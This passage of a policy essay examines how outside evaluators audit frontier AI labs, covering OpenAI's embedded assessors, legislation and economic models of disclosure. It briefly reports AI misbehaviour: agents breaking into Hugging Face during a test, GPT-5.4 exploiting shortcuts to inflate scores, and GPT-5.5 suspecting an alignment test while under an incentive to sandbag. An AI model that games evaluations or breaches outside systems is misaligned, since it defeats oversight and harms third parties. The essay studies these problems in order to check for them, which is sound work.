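- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish one report on the first claim and another on the remaining three.

METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. For this work, METR can set its own priorities, sample from intermediate versions of the model and read OpenAI's monitoring records. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on another assessment of the systems that monitor OpenAI's agents, following the exercise whose results METR published in October. Transluce, a research group that also tests AI systems, will review OpenAI's own post-training alignment evaluations for gaps.

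The fourth assessor, Goodfire, specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience will be OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought this looked a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it does less than the other three assessments to let the public check OpenAI's claims.

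Apollo has described its terms in the most detail. OpenAI will give it relevant code and data, along with training records that include the models' reasoning and rewards, and will let it query intermediate versions of the models. This access covers only agreed claims and particular models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, insecure or damaging to its intellectual property, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

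OpenAI chooses which of its employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches an assessor, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

Even after an approved conversation, Apollo cannot publish what it heard without confirmation. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement that this is true, or look for independent evidence such as a gap in the logs. If it gets neither, it cannot report the claim, but it can say that OpenAI declined to attest to something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

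This rule guards against an engineer misremembering, and a company that has formally confirmed a fact cannot easily deny it later. But it also lets OpenAI keep an accurate but embarrassing remark out of the report if Apollo cannot find the evidence elsewhere.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If they disagree about a redaction, Apollo can tell readers how it affects the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights and considers them an essential part of the pilot. Readers can then see that a disputed redaction has weakened the evidence, but they still don't learn what the missing evidence showed.

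### Whether this is what Altman promised

In September, Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer to give outside evaluators employee-like access. The table compares the deepest access each company has described in detail, and adds the other evaluators where their terms differ.

| | Anthropic, from October 2026 | OpenAI, from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Named evaluators | METR, SecureBio and Accenture's Faculty | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
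| Deepest access described in detail | Six METR staff, with tools similar to those of Anthropic's risk assessors | Six Apollo staff for four months, for agreed claims, models and periods |
| Conversations with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR | Apollo may talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved |
| What the company withholds | Customer data, privileged information and model architecture | Information that OpenAI withholds from Apollo on technical, security or intellectual property grounds |
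| Publication | METR needs no approval; SecureBio does | Apollo publishes its own conclusions, but needs attestation or independent evidence for what staff say |
| Redactions | Narrow categories defined in advance; METR may publicly question them | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo may explain the effect on its conclusions |

Critics say that OpenAI's programme falls well short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None of the assessors can read the internal Slack messages in which OpenAI staff discuss their work. Von Arx wanted interviews because employees can tell outsiders what they are missing. An assessor who must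 request evidence for an agreed claim may never learn of a better question to ask.

Nightingale researchers also warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

Staff may also hesitate to talk to evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said publicly that they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC reported that OpenAI disputed their account. Whoever is right, the dispute may make employees wary of approaching an evaluator, especially if the evaluator then has to inform OpenAI.

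OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to talk to people who are not on the approved list and have a process for getting statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally.

There is no standard, as Anthropic has also said, but Anthropic still gave METR broader access to its staff and systems, so the lack of a standard does not explain why OpenAI offered less. On the terms announced so far, OpenAI has not met the pledge. Mowshowitz, who welcomed the programme and its choice of credible partners, reached the same conclusion. He noted that OpenAI connected the programme to the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's promise. The Accord is much easier to satisfy because it requires only an independent auditor or evaluator and does not specify what access they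 should have.

Anthropic's programme also has weaknesses. Only one organisation has the access that Amodei promised. SecureBio cannot publish without Anthropic's permission, while Apollo can publish its conclusions about OpenAI. A biosecurity researcher might reasonably prefer Apollo's terms.

### Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia

The other four signatories do not appear to have publicly named an evaluator for their commitments under the Accord, though a company may have signed a contract without announcing it. Each has until 31 December to hire an external auditor, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

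Google, Meta and xAI have dealt with METR before, but METR does not name Nvidia among its partners. If all four companies chose METR, the industry would have something close to a common evaluator without agreeing on one, provided METR could find the staff. If each of the six signatories instead followed OpenAI and appointed four evaluators, there would be 24 separate engagements to staff and compare.

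### How separate evaluators could give comparable results

METR already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so labs can choose several evaluators and still share one. They could have METR investigate the same core questions about loss of control at every lab, and use other groups for biology, cybersecurity and other areas. Where labs use different evaluators, three documents published since late 2025 offer partial ways to compare the evaluators' work.

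One is *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 report by Miles Brundage and colleagues. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence a reader can place in an audit. An audit at the lowest level examines particular systems for a limited time. At the highest level, the auditor continuously verifies the company's claims, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. If Alder's auditor worked at level one and Birch's at level two, customers would know that Birch's audit was more demanding, even if the two auditors had never spoken. However, the levels grade only the audit, so a dangerous lab could receive a very thorough audit and do badly in it.

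Another is AEF-1, the standard on minimum operating conditions that SecureBio used when it disclosed that it had four days with Astra. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations. If every evaluator disclosed this, readers could tell whether a clean result came from a month of testing or from four days.

OpenAI has also published guidance on the tests themselves, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026). It separates three things that an evaluation may try to show: what a model can do at its strongest, how well safeguards resist attack, and how different models compare under equivalent conditions. Each needs a different harness, the software that gives a model its tools, tracks its work and lets it retry after mistakes.

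Suppose two evaluators want to know whether Alder's model is better at hacking than Birch's. OpenAI recommends keeping the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and using either one shared harness or a fixed set chosen in advance. If each evaluator builds the best harness it can for the model it tests, the results may show each model's strength more accurately, but a difference in scores could come from the harnesses rather than the models.

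These choices can change results substantially. In one set of hacking tests, the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. Results also depend on how evaluators judge cheating. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. It then reviewed the successes, removed those where the model had exploited a shortcut, and got about 6 hours. A less careful evaluator could have published the first estimate, which was more than twice as high.

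OpenAI therefore wants evaluators to report the claim they tested, the tasks, the exact system, the budget, the harness and how they checked for problems such as cheating or deliberate underperformance. With these details, readers can tell whether two results are comparable, but they can't always make them comparable. When METR changed the tasks and testing software for its time-horizon measurements, it retested models under the new setup. Alder's and Birch's evaluators might need to do something similar, such as first testing the same public model to see whether they get the same result.

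The guidance also leaves out much of what the new assessors will study. OpenAI wrote in a footnote that it was not trying to settle how outsiders should evaluate misalignment or a model's tendency to behave in certain ways. Those are the main subjects of Apollo's work at OpenAI and a large part of METR's.

Apollo's test of GPT-5.5 shows why it is hard to compare labs' models by scores alone. Apollo led the model to understand that high scores might block its release, to see whether it would underperform on purpose. It still answered correctly, but Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of those samples, compared with none in versions without that incentive. If another lab's model behaved equally well and showed no suspicion, the two models' scores would be the same, but the results would not be equally reassuring.

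### When the evaluators have different scopes

Common reporting rules cannot help much if the evaluators examined different things. For example, Apollo might find no attempted subversion in the models and periods that OpenAI agreed to, while METR, with its wider access at Anthropic, might describe six worrying incidents. A reader might conclude that OpenAI is safer, but METR may have found more because it could examine more. Narrow access could therefore make a lab look better, which would discourage labs from granting more. This is a serious objection to letting each lab negotiate its own scope.

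A common evaluator would not by itself make the labs' results comparable. METR's current work at Anthropic covers risks, incidents and company practices, while its first alignment assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run. Readers will not be able to use the two reports to rank the companies.

METR's three-week tests of the companies' internal monitoring come closer. But the test at Anthropic covered only some of its monitoring and security systems, and comparing the number of flaws found at each lab would be misleading without knowing how much of each system the testers covered.

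Comparability matters less if the purpose is to find and fix problems. OpenAI can fix a flaw in its monitoring without knowing whether Anthropic has a larger one. For this purpose, several specialists with different methods are probably better than one organisation that asks every lab the same questions, because a fixed set of questions soon misses new kinds of failure.

A customer choosing between labs, or a government deciding whether the whole industry should slow down, needs to compare them. Separate evaluators could make some of that comparison possible if labs accepted a minimum scope. Each evaluator would answer the same few questions, such as what share of internal agents the lab monitors, how often the monitors miss misbehaviour planted by testers, and which serious incidents occurred during a fixed period. It could then investigate whatever else it thought important.

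The labs would need to agree on those questions or let someone else set them. The minimum standards that the Accord's signatories have promised for January cover their own internal controls, and the White House statement includes no similar promise about what the outside auditors will examine.

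## The case that only a public mandate will work

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had more reason than any lab before it to let outsiders investigate freely. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the only outside investigators were three researchers, whom OpenAI admitted to its offices for six days. The investigators had to keep to seven questions fixed in advance and could not query the main model behind the breach. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from their report.

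Supporters of a public mandate argue that a lab will keep setting terms like these as long as it is free to refuse. An evaluator that pushes too hard may lose its access, and METR has acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies affected its four-company pilot. The lab with the most to hide can also stay out. If four labs have sound controls and a fifth declines to take part, no evaluator can report that the industry has its agents under control. A law could impose the same access and publication duties on every lab, with the same penalties for breaking them.

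But a mandate helps only if lawmakers define the problem correctly. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, already requires labs to report critical safety incidents. The Hugging Face breach did not trigger that duty, Goyal and colleagues write, because the law covers only a narrow set of harms, along with risks from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, has a similar gap. It covers incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", but the breach began inside a test, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes.

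### The FRONTIER Act's licensed evaluators

The most detailed U.S. federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It treats any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, with no exception for tests, so it would probably have required OpenAI to report the breach to the government within 72 hours.

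A developer's other duties would depend on its size:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish a report on each new model and disclose serious incidents to the government.
- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and hire a third party every year to audit whether it has followed it.
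- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period must also hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), an evaluator with a licence from the Commerce Department.

The thresholds include affiliates, so a lab with little revenue of its own could still meet them if it belonged to a large group. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, puts the number of top-tier companies at roughly five.

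The yearly auditor and the IVO would check different things. Suppose Alder's framework promises to monitor half of its internal agents. If Alder does so, the auditor would report that it had complied, but the IVO would still have to judge whether half was enough.

Both examiners would have a right to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need. A lab could still impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises, but the IVO would have to describe any important limit on its access. At least every six months, the IVO would send its report to the Commerce Department and the lab at the same time, so the lab could not keep an unfavorable report from the government. The lab would then have 30 days to publish the report. It could redact trade secrets and some other information but would have to justify each redaction, and officials could ask the department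 to review any that seemed too broad.

Unlike METR's pilot, this scheme could be enforced. A lab that refused access could have to pay up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation lasted. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could suspend work on the model or its use, including use inside the company.

Even so, the FRONTIER Act would not create a common evaluator. The department could license any number of IVOs, and each applicant would propose its own benchmarks and methods. Congress's auditors would report every year on barriers to "a competitive and robust IVO market". The labs would all have to hire an IVO, and their assessments would have to meet the same minimum requirements. They could all choose the same IVO, but the bill would not require or encourage it.

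The choice of IVO would matter because the bill sets a vague pass mark. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose Alder's model offers $20 billion in benefits and might contribute to a disaster costing $500 billion. An evaluator who puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000 would calculate an expected loss of $500 million and pass the model, while one who puts it at 1 in 10 would calculate a loss of $50 billion and fail it. No existing test can settle which estimate is right, and Alder would prefer to hire the first evaluator.

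The bill includes some protection against this. The department could order another assessment to check an IVO's findings, and it would have to revoke the licence of an IVO that passed models with inadequate safeguards. A single evaluator for the top tier would do more to stop labs from seeking out a lenient one, but its mistakes would affect every lab.

Groups that want stricter rules have welcomed the bill with reservations. In a statement that Capitol Releases reproduced, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" but wanted changes. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) gives a similar assessment.

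### The bill's prospects and the fight over state law

H.R. 9925 has three sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), but it had not left committee by September. Unless it becomes law first, it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises Politico reporting that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a separate bill on testing and auditing.

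Even if Congress acted quickly, the assessments would be slow to start. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest labs would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an IVO. If the law took effect on 1 March 2027 and the department used all its time, the deadline for hiring an IVO would be late August 2028 at the earliest.

The main dispute is over what happens to state laws. The July text would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets. In November Trahan instead proposed a federal floor, which would let stricter state laws remain in force. She has not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's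 *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

If one federal law replaced the state rules, a single assessment could satisfy every American regulator. If federal law only set a minimum, a lab might need one evaluator for the federal government and another for a stricter state, unless the state accepted the federal report. Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, wants one national standard and told a panel in December that the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach or not". *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that Congress should match the strongest state protections. A strong federal law could satisfy both men. Industry might also accept stricter auditing in return for a single set of rules,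 though CCIA has not offered that trade.

### What the states have enacted

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026, and neither makes a lab hire one.

SB 813 also uses the term "independent verification organisation", but for a voluntary scheme. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating evaluators with proven expertise and independence. The law states that no developer has to engage one. Evaluators get no right of access, so they will have to negotiate it with each lab. They must report annually to the agency and the legislature on their own methods, funding and governance, but don't have to report what they found at the labs. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible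 framework".

The law may still encourage labs to hire a designated evaluator. If someone sues a lab over harm from its model, the court can treat an audit against a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence. SB 813 also requires the agency to bring together safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards, which gives rivals an official place to work on a common one. Where practicable, the agency must also accept reports prepared to meet similar requirements elsewhere, which could spare an evaluator from repeating work done for a federal regulator. An earlier version of the bill would have created a state standards commission, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law leaves the work to the existing agency.

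California's AB 1405 requires the state to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors must avoid conflicts of interest and may not seek a job with a client during an audit. The public can report misconduct, and a state agency can investigate and remove auditors from the registry. These rules should make it harder to sell a worthless audit, but they do not move labs toward using the same auditor.

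New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but not to hire an outside auditor. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. Ordering audits creates demand for auditors, but each lab can still choose its own unless the state names one.

### What the EU AI Act allows

Unlike most American proposals, the EU AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and to reduce any serious risks they find. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Labs that sign its safety chapter agree to bring in independent external evaluators. The two main exceptions are when the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe and when the lab has searched and found nobody qualified. Signatories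 also send detailed reports to the European Commission's AI Office and publish summaries where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks. Meta refused to sign the code, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

Besides giving labs another duty to find an evaluator, the Act lets the AI Office examine a model itself if a lab's documents are not enough or if the office suspects a risk across the EU. The office can demand access through an API or to source code, appoint independent experts, and fine a lab that refuses. Its enforcement powers date from August 2026. If the office sent the same experts to every lab, it would create a common evaluator without needing the labs to agree. But the Act treats these examinations as investigations, not as routine checks before every release.

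### A single government examiner

The American AI Security Act, a November bill by the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, would go further than any of these. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) their most powerful models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that a lab would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

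This would be a true common evaluator, since one body would examine every covered lab and no lab could choose a different one. But it would leave out much of what METR and Apollo study, such as how agents behave inside the company. MeriTalk describes no duty to publish the results, and an intelligence agency would probably keep most of them secret, so the public might learn only that the model was released.

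| Law or bill | Status on 4 December 2026 | Who examines the lab | Would it create a common evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | House bill; Trahan is rewriting it | An auditor and, at the largest labs, a licensed IVO | No, only a duty to hire one |
| American AI Security Act | House bill, in committee | The NSA | Yes, for weapons and cyber risks |
| California SB 813 | Law; criteria due by 2028 | A designated evaluator, if the lab wants one | No |
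| California AB 1405 | Law; registry due by 2029 | A registered auditor, if the lab needs a covered audit | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Law; takes effect in January 2027 | Nobody from outside by requirement | No |
| EU AI Act and code | In force | External evaluators under the code; the AI Office if it investigates | Only if the AI Office uses its powers on every lab |

### Government institutes as the shared body

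Congress could build on existing work, because two government institutes already test models from rival labs. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June.

In August 2024 the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year it and the British institute tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, both before release. The two government institutes tested each model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and published their findings. Their report on o1 compared its results with those of Anthropic's Claude models, a kind of comparison between rivals that METR's later pilot avoided.

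The institutes continued working with both labs after the US body changed its name to CAISI. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which was already on the market, and that OpenAI had fixed them.

A government institute does not need a lab's money or its business. It can also use classified intelligence about attackers' aims, which a nonprofit generally cannot. But both institutes have relied on agreements with labs, so a lab can refuse to sign or can hand over less than they ask for. In that respect they are no stronger than METR. Google DeepMind gave the British institute only limited access in 2024, and the institute had no legal power to demand more.

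Under a February 2025 plan to extend this testing to more companies, Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, agreed to design new evaluations with the US institute. A developer could have Scale test its model once and, if it wished, share the results with a network of institutes from ten nations. Governments would avoid paying to build their own testing facilities, and developers would not have to repeat the same test in several countries.

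Of all the arrangements so far, this plan came closest to combining a shared test with mutual recognition. But the developer decided whether to take the test and whether any government saw the result, so it could withhold a bad score. The plan also depended on Scale remaining neutral. Four months later Meta bought 49% of Scale, and a rival lab would have had good reason to hesitate before letting it test unreleased models. A public body would avoid this conflict of interest because the labs it examines could not buy it.

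Lawmakers have considered giving CAISI more to do. A June draft from Rep. Lori Trahan's office would have had the centre license the private evaluators, but the July bill gave that job to a new under secretary at the Commerce Department. Ведомости's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that a summer bill co-written by Obernolte would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 to develop and test safety rules and monitor the industry. House Republicans hope to pass it before the new Congress meets. METR, a nonprofit, has recently raised money at a comparable rate, so that budget would not give the government a decisive advantage over even one such organisation.

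### The review framework the White House will not publish

The Trump administration has chosen voluntary review. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, it told agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk, the order expressly rules out using the framework to require a licence or permission for new models.

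In August officials briefed a few technology firms on the finished framework and told them it would not be made public, Semafor reported. The officials also said they would hold a public event later that month to promote it.

People in the industry objected that firms outside the meeting might not volunteer because they wouldn't know enough about what it involved. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, feared something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach and called the plan a de facto licensing regime. A lab that wants government contracts or fears displeasing an official may not feel free to refuse a review, even if it legally can.

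The government has a reason to keep its test questions secret: labs could train their models to pass them, and attackers could learn from them which abilities worry the authorities most. But officials could publish who qualifies, how long a review lasts and what happens after a bad result without revealing the questions. The administration has kept those rules private too, which makes it hard for anyone to check whether it treats all labs alike. Equal treatment is supposed to be the main advantage of a public evaluator.

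### Objections to a public evaluator

A government that can stop a model can use that power to reward friends and punish critics. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary, whose department also decides which Nvidia chips may go to China, suspend a model. According to Lau and colleagues, House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the current secretary's family influenced his handling of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. A spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Whatever the investigation finds, a lab would not want its release date to depend on an official whose impartiality is in dispute.

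The bill includes some safeguards against this. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding of danger. The lab could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Private IVOs, not political appointees, would do the regular assessments. These limits would make it harder for a secretary to punish a lab without evidence, but they would do much less to prevent favouritism, because nobody could force him to act against a lab he wanted to protect.

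Another objection is that officials know less about frontier models than the people who build them. Gottheimer counters that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He is right about clearances, but a government body would face the same shortage of specialists as private evaluators, and labs can pay specialists far more than either can. The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists while remaining responsible for the whole, so a generalist auditor could hire SecureBio for biology.

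The risk of leaks is a harder objection to answer. A government office would be as tempting a target as any other common evaluator, and under the FRONTIER Act any state attorney general could opt in to receive the assessments too. The bill exempts the assessments from freedom of information requests, which would keep journalists and competitors from obtaining them that way but would not stop a hacker. The NSA is used to guarding secrets, but a French or Chinese developer would be reluctant to send its best model to an American spy agency that might study it for weaknesses to exploit.

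National rivalry limits how widely a public evaluator could be shared. The ten-nation network in the Scale plan did not include China, and an American law could not easily make a Chinese lab open its training records. Opponents of regulation conclude that strict rules would slow American labs while Chinese labs carried on. The size of the slowdown would depend on how the rules were designed. Under the American AI Security Act, a review could delay a release by up to 60 days. The FRONTIER Act would let a lab release a model without waiting for the IVO's next report, unless the government issued an emergency order. For labs that compete mainly with one another, a national rule would also apply to all their closest rivals at once.

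The last objection is that legislators might write today's immature tests into law. Goyal and colleagues offer some evidence that even a fixed rule on access could be a mistake. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied each auditor's size, its access to the model and the number of questions it could ask. More questions and larger auditors helped more than deeper access in measuring whether a model treated two groups differently, but access to the model's internal layers was decisive in catching a developer who submitted a false response. For detecting lies by language models, access to a single internal layer brought most of the benefit.

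The first two experiments used small models that the researchers had built themselves, and the third used four openly available language models, so the results may not carry over to a frontier lab. Still, they suggest that a law guaranteeing every evaluator the same fixed level of access would give some too little and others more than they needed. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by basing access on what the evaluator reasonably needs. It would also require IVOs to update their methods as the technology changes, and they would lose their licences if those methods became obsolete. But under flexible rules, a lab and its evaluator can argue for months about what is reasonably necessary, and a lab releasing a new model every few weeks could gain a lot from that delay.

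## Whether competition rewards or punishes outside testing

How hard a lab resists an evaluator depends partly on how it expects the results to affect its business, whether or not testing is mandatory. In one economic theory, competition pushes nearly every lab to accept testing, because customers assume the worst of a lab that discloses nothing. In another, each lab avoids testing because it fears being the only one to expose its faults. The theories rest on different assumptions about what customers can see and how much one lab gains when another's faults are exposed, and the events of 2026 provide some evidence on both.

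### Why silence should look bad

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out what is now called the unravelling argument. It applies when a seller knows its product's quality, buyers do not, and the seller can prove that quality but cannot fake the proof. An outside evaluator could supply that kind of proof for AI safety.

Suppose four labs have true safety scores of 90, 70, 50 and 30. Customers know the four scores but not which lab has which, so they value any lab that hasn't disclosed its score at the average of all the labs that haven't.

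1. If all four stay silent, customers value each at 60. The lab with 90 gains 30 points by disclosing.
2. The other three now average 50, so the lab with 70 gains 20 by disclosing.
3. The last two average 40, so the lab with 50 gains 10.
4. Only the lab with 30 is left. Customers know exactly what its silence means, so it has nothing to gain or lose by disclosing.

Now suppose that disclosing also loses a lab 15, which represents staff time, a delayed release or a leaked secret. The top lab still discloses, because it gets 75, compared with 60 for staying silent. The next lab does too, because 55 is better than 50. But the lab with 50 would get 35, less than the 40 it gets by staying silent, so the last two labs don't disclose. No lab would disclose if the loss were above 30, and only the weakest would stay silent if it were below 10. An evaluator can therefore bring in another lab by slightly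 reducing the burden of participation, as METR tried to do in its four-company pilot.

However, some concessions that make testing easier for labs to accept also stop customers from drawing conclusions from a lab's absence. METR's pilot let labs withdraw without public disclosure, so a lab missing from the report might have refused, left after reading its private results, or never been asked.

Suppose testing and publishing are free, but the evaluator has only enough staff to ask half the labs, chosen at random, to take part, and customers don't know which labs were asked. The labs that would score 90 and 70 have no published score half the time, while those that would score 50 and 30 never have one. The average for a lab without a published score is then about 53, counting the 90 and 70 at half weight. The lab with 50 therefore does better by not publishing its score.

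Scores that customers cannot compare cause a similar problem. If one evaluator gives Alder 70 after a month of testing and another gives Birch 75 after four days, a sensible customer may give both labs the same credit. A joint report that doesn't name the labs behind its findings gives customers no way to tell the labs apart. If all four labs joined one, customers would value each at 60. The safest lab would lose 30 points of credit, and the least safe would gain 30. Such a report should appeal most to the labs that would otherwise hold out, and least to the lab with the best record.

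The argument also treats safety as one number. A real lab could publish a good result on biological weapons risk but nothing about the AI agents it uses internally, and few customers would know what was missing.

### Two labs waiting for each other

The unravelling argument leaves out the risk that a lab's results will help its competitors. A game with illustrative payoffs shows how much that risk can matter.

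Two labs, Alder and Birch, each decide whether to submit to the same evaluator. If both submit, each gets a payoff of 2, because the public trusts both more and neither looks unusually bad. If only Alder submits, it gets −2 from the delay and bad headlines, while Birch gets 1 from customers who switch. If neither submits, both get 0.

Let p be the probability Alder assigns to Birch submitting. Submitting is worth 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2 to Alder, and declining is worth p. Alder therefore submits only if p is above 2/3. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both labs prefer mutual testing, but neither submits if each doubts the other enough.

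If customers or the law impose a penalty of 1 on any lab that declines, declining is worth only p − 1, and the threshold falls to 1/3. Alder would then submit even if it thought Birch would probably refuse.

Without the charge, the labs face a prisoner's dilemma if a decliner gains 3 from a rival's exposed faults. If Birch submits, Alder gets 3 by declining and 2 by submitting. If Birch declines, Alder gets 0 by declining and −2 by submitting. Each lab does better by declining, whatever the other does, so both decline and get 0, although each would get 2 if both submitted.

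| Version of the game | Both submit | Alder submits, Birch declines | Neither submits | When Alder submits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2 each | Alder −2, Birch 1 | 0 each | If p is above 2/3 |
| Decliners pay 1 | 2 each | Alder −2, Birch 0 | −1 each | If p is above 1/3 |
| Decliner gains 3 from a rival's faults | 2 each | Alder −2, Birch 3 | 0 each | Never |

If Alder publicly binds itself to testing, Birch does better by following in the first two versions, but in the third it would let Alder go alone. A charge of 1 would not change that, but a charge above 2 would make submitting the better choice in all three versions, whatever the other lab did.

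### Choosing a strict or a lenient evaluator

A lab that accepts testing can often choose who does it. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, studied sponsors who need a certifier to persuade others to adopt a product or an idea. The sponsor first picks a certifier, knowing that some are more sympathetic to sponsors and others care more about quality for users. The certifier then examines the offering and either endorses it or refuses, and may demand changes to its features or price. Finally, users decide whether to adopt it.

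A stricter evaluator is less likely to approve a model, but its approval persuades more users or makes them willing to pay more. Suppose 60 of every 100 models are safe. A lenient evaluator passes all 60 and 20 unsafe ones, so 75% of the models it passes are safe. A strict evaluator passes the same 60 and only four unsafe ones, so about 94% are safe. If customers want to be 70% sure that a model is safe, a lab should choose the lenient evaluator, which passes 80 models out of 100 instead of 64. If a hospital wants to be 90% sure, the lenient evaluator's approval isn't enough and the lab needs the strict one.

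Lerner and Tirole found that sponsors of more attractive offerings choose friendlier certifiers and make fewer concessions to users. A lab that customers distrust therefore has to accept a stricter evaluator than a lab whose model is already in demand. OpenAI's terms for outsiders did become more generous as its troubles grew, from six days on site after the Hugging Face breach to four months for Apollo. But customers also liked its new model, which may help explain why it still offered less access than Anthropic.

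Their model also implies that labs have a commercial reason to prefer a wide choice of evaluators over a single common one. When the range of certifiers is limited, a sponsor that leaves the design to the certifier has to concede more to users than it would like.

Lerner and Tirole found that regulation could not improve on private choices when an offering was mildly attractive, and that partial regulation did harm when the offering was attractive. Those results may not carry over to frontier AI, where much of the harm can fall on people who never chose the product. For example, Hugging Face did not buy the agents that broke into it, so OpenAI's customers had no particular reason to demand a test that would have protected Hugging Face.

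### What a delay costs

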